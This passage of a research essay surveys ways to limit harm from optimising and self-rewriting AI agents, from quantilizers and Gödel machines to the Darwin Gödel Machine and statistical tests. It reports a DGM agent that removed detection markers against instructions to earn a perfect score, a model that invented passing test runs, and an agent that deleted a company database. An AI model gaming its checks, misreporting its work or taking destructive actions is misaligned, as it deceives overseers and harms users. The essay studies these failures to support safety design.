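Another, more ordinary problem with best-of-n is that the more candidates a program compares, the more likely the winning score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a certain point, and introduces a more cautious method that doesn't.

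*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect in a small Llama model that generated up to 512 answers to each question. A reward model, a program trained to predict how good people will find an answer, chose among them. The researchers also trained a second program to recognise typical answers, and tried subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual ones.

| Test | Reward model, best number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | With penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
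|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty works a little like a trusted distribution because it keeps the choice close to what the model normally writes. On the two harder tests, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer.

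*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if the goal is a high win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which its answer is the better one. This goal is reasonable for a chatbot, but a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one each count as one loss, so win rate isn't much use for judging dangerous actions.

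More search can also defeat a safety check. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks, some near human hands. The robot's model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the simulator. The last row averages over all three.

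| Method | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With a flawed simulator, searching was slightly better than not searching, but most of the safety improvement disappeared. In some tasks, more search made the robot more dangerous. On the hardest tasks near people, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the share of runs with violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked this group of tasks because the effect was strong, and it had only 50 runs per setting.

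They also tried discarding every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the robot still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates, and in 161 with 75. All of these actions had passed the check, so a stricter filter based on the same predictions couldn't have removed them.

Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, is close to what a quantilizer does, and it helped somewhat. For two of the three kinds of error, the best setting raised safe completion by about four points and lowered violations by more than two. The gain was smaller for the third kind, and too much randomness removed most of the benefit. However, these experiments measured fairly common errors, not the rare disasters that Taylor's limit is meant for.

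### When the trusted distribution does not fit

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a car scored points for being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people and beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

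The limit covers harm but not lost benefits, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose each usual action has a hidden effect that is equally likely to be a gain of 100 or a loss of 100. People break even on average, but the losses alone have an expected size of 50. At q = 0.1, the limit on expected loss is ten times that, or 500, which is useless because no action can lose more than 100. The quantilizer might choose only actions that cause losses. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. In the 2019 article *When to use quantilization*, Carey argued that broad, autonomous tasks are often like this, and that only imitation then has any guarantee.

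A new task may also need actions that people hardly ever take. If only one in a million of the actions people take would solve it, q has to be about one in a million for the agent to find such an action reliably, and the limit on harm rises to a million times the usual level.

A familiar action may be less safe than it looks. Engineers often delete storage volumes but rarely cause disasters, largely because they normally know what is on the volume. The PocketOS agent apparently didn't know. An agent that copies the deletion but not the lookup before it isn't drawing from the distribution that people trust. So the trusted distribution has to include the checks people make and what they do after a bad result.

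### Risk that builds up over many steps

The limit applies to a single decision. If an assistant makes 1,000 separate decisions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If people made the same decisions with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each time, it would be 10%.

The increase can be far larger if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the trusted distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the sequence as a program. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes each trade at most twice as likely as usual. But over a million trades, the quantilizer could spell out a particular harmful program, which coin tosses would essentially never produce. With T separate decisions, a given combination can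 become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely, which is 1,024 times for ten decisions at q = 0.5.

The agent can avoid this by ranking whole plans and choosing once from the top fraction, so that the 1/q limit applies to the harm from the entire task. However, the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to policies, which specify an action for every situation the agent may meet. Choosing once for the whole task also gives the agent less freedom at each step, because all the steps must share one modest increase in probability.

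### A satisficer that builds a maximiser

Quantilizing is a form of satisficing, and Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a general objection to satisficing agents. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected result reaches a set level. If it can rewrite itself, an easy way to reach that level is to become a maximiser, since a maximiser's expected result is at least as good. A satisficer may therefore be about as dangerous as a maximiser.

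A reader gave an example in which an agent can succeed only by rewriting itself. The agent is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. It gets eight if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, the host offers nine, then ten if it refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, which raises the expected prize to exactly nine.

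Others replied that an agent which chooses a complete strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. That answers the example but only partly answers Armstrong, because such an agent would behave like a maximiser anyway. Another reader pointed out that Armstrong's agent is satisfied if the average number of paperclips is high enough, so it would accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number. Simon's stricter standard, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, would rule that gamble out.

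MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid the problem, because building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never hand a task over to a maximiser, a quantilizer will do so at most 1/q times as often as they do. This is a good reply as long as such actions are rare in the trusted distribution. It is weaker for an agent that imitates software developers, who often start optimisation programs.

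### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, in a project called SatisfIA, dropped the maximum altogether. Their agents try to make the expected result equal a target, or fall within a target range, which they call an aspiration. In the basic version, the agent works as follows:

1. It works backwards through its model of the world to find the lowest and highest expected result that it could get after each possible action.
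2. It picks one action that can bring the expected result to the target or below, and another that can bring it to the target or above.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range that is now possible, and repeats the steps.

The researchers proved that the average result equals the target if the model is correct and the target is within reach at the start.

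Their example is an agent shopping for apples, which the market sells in packs of three. The agent can buy one or two packs. Walking always gets it there in time, but public transport fails one time in three, and then it gets no apples. Suppose the target is three apples. The agent can walk and buy one pack, which always gives it three. It can also take public transport and, if it arrives in time, toss a coin to choose between one pack and two, which gives it zero, three or six apples with equal probability. This second plan also averages three apples, but it yields exactly three only a third of the time.

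Many plans usually meet a target, but only one or a few reach the maximum, so the designer can favour the safer plans that meet the target. The target alone doesn't ensure safety, because an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could get the right temperature on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Good safety criteria proved hard to write. In another example, the agent had a week to gather 14 apples and could pick or eat up to six a day. With one simple rule against extremes, it picked six on each of the first two days. With another, it did nothing for four days and had to pick six on each of the last two. Heitzig and colleagues attribute this to rules that consider only the next step, and are working on criteria that take later steps into account. They also advise against following any criterion too strictly, because an agent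 that minimised an imperfect measure of danger would be a maximiser again. Their basic design also doesn't stop an agent from getting another program to maximise on its behalf.

Meeting a target doesn't limit hidden harm by itself, but a designer could add Taylor's idea and have the agent draw actions from the trusted distribution until one meets the target. If a fifth of the usual actions meet it, each of those becomes five times as likely, so expected harm can rise at most fivefold. If only one in 1,000 meets it, expected harm could rise as much as a thousandfold, so an easy target protects much better than an ambitious one.

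## Self-rewriting programs that demand a proof before each change

A quantilizer takes unchecked actions but limits the harm they are likely to do. A much stricter rule is to prove that each action is right before taking it. Researchers have applied this rule mainly to programs that rewrite their own code, because one bad rewrite could spoil every later decision, including decisions about further rewrites.

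The best-known design is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

### Counting the time spent looking for a proof

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its environment and its goal. The usual goal is to maximise u, the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

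The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof about it. The machine carries out the rewrite only if it has proved that, at some time t,

u(switch to the new code at t) > u(keep the old code at t).

The right-hand side includes everything the old code might still achieve, such as finding a better rewrite later, and accounts for the time this would take. The house seller makes the same comparison when he weighs an offer against the value of waiting for more offers. The proof also covers the code that runs the proof search, so the machine doesn't need a separate program to decide how long to keep searching.

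Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. It therefore changes its plan only enough to set off, and decides on the details later.

Checking a proof and switching programs also take time, so the proof has to specify when the switch will happen. If the machine wouldn't be ready by then, it doesn't switch.

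### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal" in a fairly narrow sense. If the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows directly from the inequality, whose right-hand side is the expected utility of waiting. The machine may still never find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may also have to pass over good rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove.

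If the axioms describe the world wrongly, or if the goal leaves out some kind of harm, a Gödel machine can correctly prove that it should make a harmful rewrite. The proof requirement also applies only to rewrites. The initial problem solver acts from the start without proving anything, so a careless one could delete a company's database, as the PocketOS agent did.

No practical version has followed, partly because the search for a proof could take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries many small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its starting probability. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If that program would find the proof in 1,000 steps, the searcher might need about 10²³ steps, which would take three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls this search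 optimal because the slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could rewrite the searcher to be faster, but it would have to find a proof first.

The other difficulty is that nobody can write suitable axioms for most useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent. The tool should help, but it may confuse a language model trained on a different set-up, and no one knows how to derive its effect from first principles. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible Gödel machine was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. Several systems built since then replace proof with testing.

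Schmidhuber argued that when there is no proof that a rewrite helps, people can't do much better than a Gödel machine. This isn't very convincing, since people adopt many improvements without proof because they worked in trials. A Gödel machine could also use trial results, because its axioms can include probability theory, but it would still need a formal model of how those results relate to future performance.

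### Why a proof-requiring agent cannot approve its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simpler agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). It takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action achieves its goal. They wanted the agent to be able to build a successor with the same goal and rule, which could then build another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the most straightforward version, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents this.

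By Löb's theorem, a set of axioms that can prove "if S is provable from these axioms, then S is true" can also prove S. So the axioms can't establish in general that whatever they prove is true, but only for each statement they can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's discovery that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged set proves that T doesn't prove S. But the enlarged set is inconsistent only if T proves S, so it also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

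The agent gets stuck when it tries to approve a successor:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal, and the parent can prove this from the successor's code.
2. The parent can therefore prove that if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b achieves the goal.
3. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that b really does achieve the goal. It needs the extra step "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal".
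4. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs this step for every action the successor might consider, including bad ones.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove the step for every action, it could also prove that every action achieves the goal.
6. T can't prove that if it is sound, so the parent can't finish its proof, and its rule forbids it to build the successor.

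Suppose the goal is to keep customers' data intact, and one possible action is to delete the live database. The parent would have to prove "if T proves that deleting the database keeps the data intact, then it does". If T could prove that sentence, it could also prove that deleting the database keeps the data intact. The sentence seems harmless because T should never prove that about deleting the database.

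The successor would be exactly as reliable as its parent, so the refusal is a false alarm. The parent could approve each of the successor's actions separately, but then it would gain little from a successor that can think of things the parent hasn't. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents this as part of the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more capable.

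The Gödel machine may have the same problem. Schmidhuber argues that a proof for one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the new code keeps rewriting itself whenever it finds a proof, the first proof may have to assume that later proofs are trustworthy.

### Ways out and what they give up

One solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. A parent with stronger axioms can prove that the weaker ones are sound, so it can trust whatever the successor proves. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and a parent with three levels of axioms below its own can have only three generations of successors. Researchers have found constructions that allow unlimited generations, but these rely on unusual axioms or a weaker definition of success.

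An agent can also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent could build a successor that it considers 99.9% likely to be sound. But the remaining risk adds up over the generations, as a quantilizer's risk does over many decisions, and the agent's probabilities may be wrong.

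A third approach is to prove only that certain properties of the system hold however it changes. Amin proposes this in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, where each self-modification must carry such a proof. One such property might be that the program never sends a payment without approval. If a fixed checker outside the program tests these proofs, the program doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But the program can't improve the checker, and a proof about payments doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

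Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in the most general setting, no procedure that always finishes can accept every available improvement and reject everything else. For example, a program could contain a copy of the procedure, run it on itself, and then behave badly if the procedure accepts it and well if the procedure rejects it. Few real updates are built like this, so a procedure could still work well on ordinary changes. A procedure that rejects every change never accepts a bad one, but it also allows no improvements.

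### The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing

Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself and dropped the proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent can change its own code, including its tools and instructions, but not the language model it runs on, which in the main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round has four steps:

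1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model reads records of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

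A new agent can be kept even if it scores lower than its parent. The researchers kept weaker agents because some later led to strong ones, and the line that produced the best agent included two drops in score. Their formula for choosing parents gives a weight of 0.10 to an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring, and 0.12 to one that solves 30% and has none. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

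After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change was an editing tool that replaces a quoted passage only if it appears exactly once, much like the safest method in Althoubi's tests.

Some of the measured gain comes from picking the agent with the highest score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set wasn't simply easier. Most agents in the SWE-bench run were tested on at most 60 tasks, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

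The improvement was still real, even though the model that proposed changes could see SWE-bench's private tests and might have suggested changes that fitted only those tasks. When the researchers gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. The researchers also looked by hand for changes that fitted only the SWE-bench tasks and found none.

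One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Versions without self-modification or without an archive did worse, but they cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have achieved with the same money.

The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access. They also monitored the code changes, recorded each agent's ancestry and didn't use the agents for real work. They reported no harmful behaviour. These precautions gave much of the protection that proof gives in a Gödel machine, because a bad change could damage little beyond the copy of the agent that contained it.

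### A perfect score without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When the model had a long conversation to read, it sometimes wrote out a made-up test run with passing results instead of running the tests.

To detect this, the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another, node 114, had scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original code.

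Node 114 had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent a test run, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code.

A rule that kept the highest-scoring agent would have picked node 114 over the agent that had made real progress. More test tasks wouldn't have helped, because the detector would have failed on those too. The researchers understood what had happened by reading the change.

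Later systems have mostly improved the search or let the program change more of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The DGM's method for choosing parents was fixed, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the program can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This gives the program more ways to improve, but also more places in its code where it could interfere with a test.

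### Statistical tests with a fixed budget for errors

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a standard stricter than a benchmark score but weaker than proof. Their program adopts a change only after it passes a statistical test on fresh examples, and all the tests share one allowance for mistakes over the program's lifetime.

A separate allowance for each test isn't enough. If a program tests 40 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. To keep the total within δ, the k-th test can have an allowance of

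αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which stays below δ however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the allowance is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most the sum of the allowances, so it can't exceed 5%.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. The program starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the new version each time it compares the two versions on a fresh example. If the new version isn't better on average, the bets aren't favourable, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $1/α is at most α. The program can therefore check the results after every example and stop as soon as it has $1/α. If it stakes half its money each time, it needs ten straight wins to reach the $40 required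 for the first test, and 19 to reach the $2,200 required for the tenth.

The researchers tried this on a program that chose settings for a numerical calculation, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each:

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs that adopted a non-improvement | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% allowance for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
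| Shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing prevented nearly all the bad changes, but it took about nine times as many comparisons as the quick screen and raised the final success rate by only two points. The shared budget did no better than a separate allowance for each test. In a second experiment with made-up effects, the shared budget reduced mistakes from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, and the program ended up with worse results because it also rejected more good changes.

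Confirming a small improvement takes many comparisons. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a number that is always enough. If the program should accept a real improvement 90% of the time with a 2.5% allowance, that number is about 2,400 for a gain of ten percentage points and about 240,000 for a gain of one point. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that price, running both versions on 2,400 tasks would cost about $28,000, more than the whole DGM run. A better test would need fewer comparisons, but probably still too many to run on every new agent.

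An image classifier is much quicker to test. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues' program proposed changes to a classifier's training and compared the old and new versions on 25,000 random draws from a fixed set of images. The first new version was right on 3,941 draws where the old one was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old one was right, so the program adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but on the fresh draws it was right on 401 where the earlier version was wrong, and wrong on 405 where the earlier version was right, so the program kept the earlier version. Each comparison took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. Two attempts show that the procedure can run, but not how often it makes mistakes. The researchers also no longer count several of their earlier results as confirmed improvements.

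A fixed risk budget may eventually stop a program from improving. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two requirements for a check on an endless series of changes. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while the chances of accepting a safe one must add up without limit. These requirements can conflict, because as the risk allowed for each change shrinks, the program needs stronger evidence to accept it. Wu and colleagues proved that if there is a fixed limit on the strength of evidence from each new test, the expected number of changes the program adopts is finite.

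The guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a program that changes itself may change the kind of work it does. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a similar budget with corrections for such shifts, and its program rejects a change when unsure. The individual statistical methods are well established, but Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved the combination safe.

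### What each standard leaves unchecked

| Standard | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, as in the Gödel machine | The change is better than continuing to search, if the axioms are true | A search that may never finish, and good changes lost for lack of a proof | Whether the axioms fit the world and the goal includes every harm |
| Statistical test with a shared budget | At most a set chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't raise the average score | Many fresh trials, and stronger evidence for each later attempt | Rare disasters, new conditions and anything the score leaves out |
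| Benchmark score, as in the DGM | Nothing beyond the result on the tasks tested | One set of trials per change | Luck, cheating and anything the score leaves out |

Wu and colleagues require that the program be unable to alter the test, its data or the record of its budget. This rule would have stopped node 114 if the protected test had included the code that wrote the markers. The DGM hid the detector from the agents but let them edit that code.

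Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose a change helps with most tasks but erases a database once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this, and if the disaster occurs, it counts as one failed task in the score. A proof could rule it out, but only if someone had included databases in the goal.

Unlike a proof, a trial also requires running the new code. This did little harm in the DGM's sandbox, because the system could discard a bad agent and go back to an earlier one. But if the only realistic trial is on a company's live systems, the trial is itself an unchecked action. A developer could first prove one narrow property, such as that the new code has no permission to delete anything, and then test whether the code is useful. Aircraft engineers do something similar when they verify the backup controller but not the main one.
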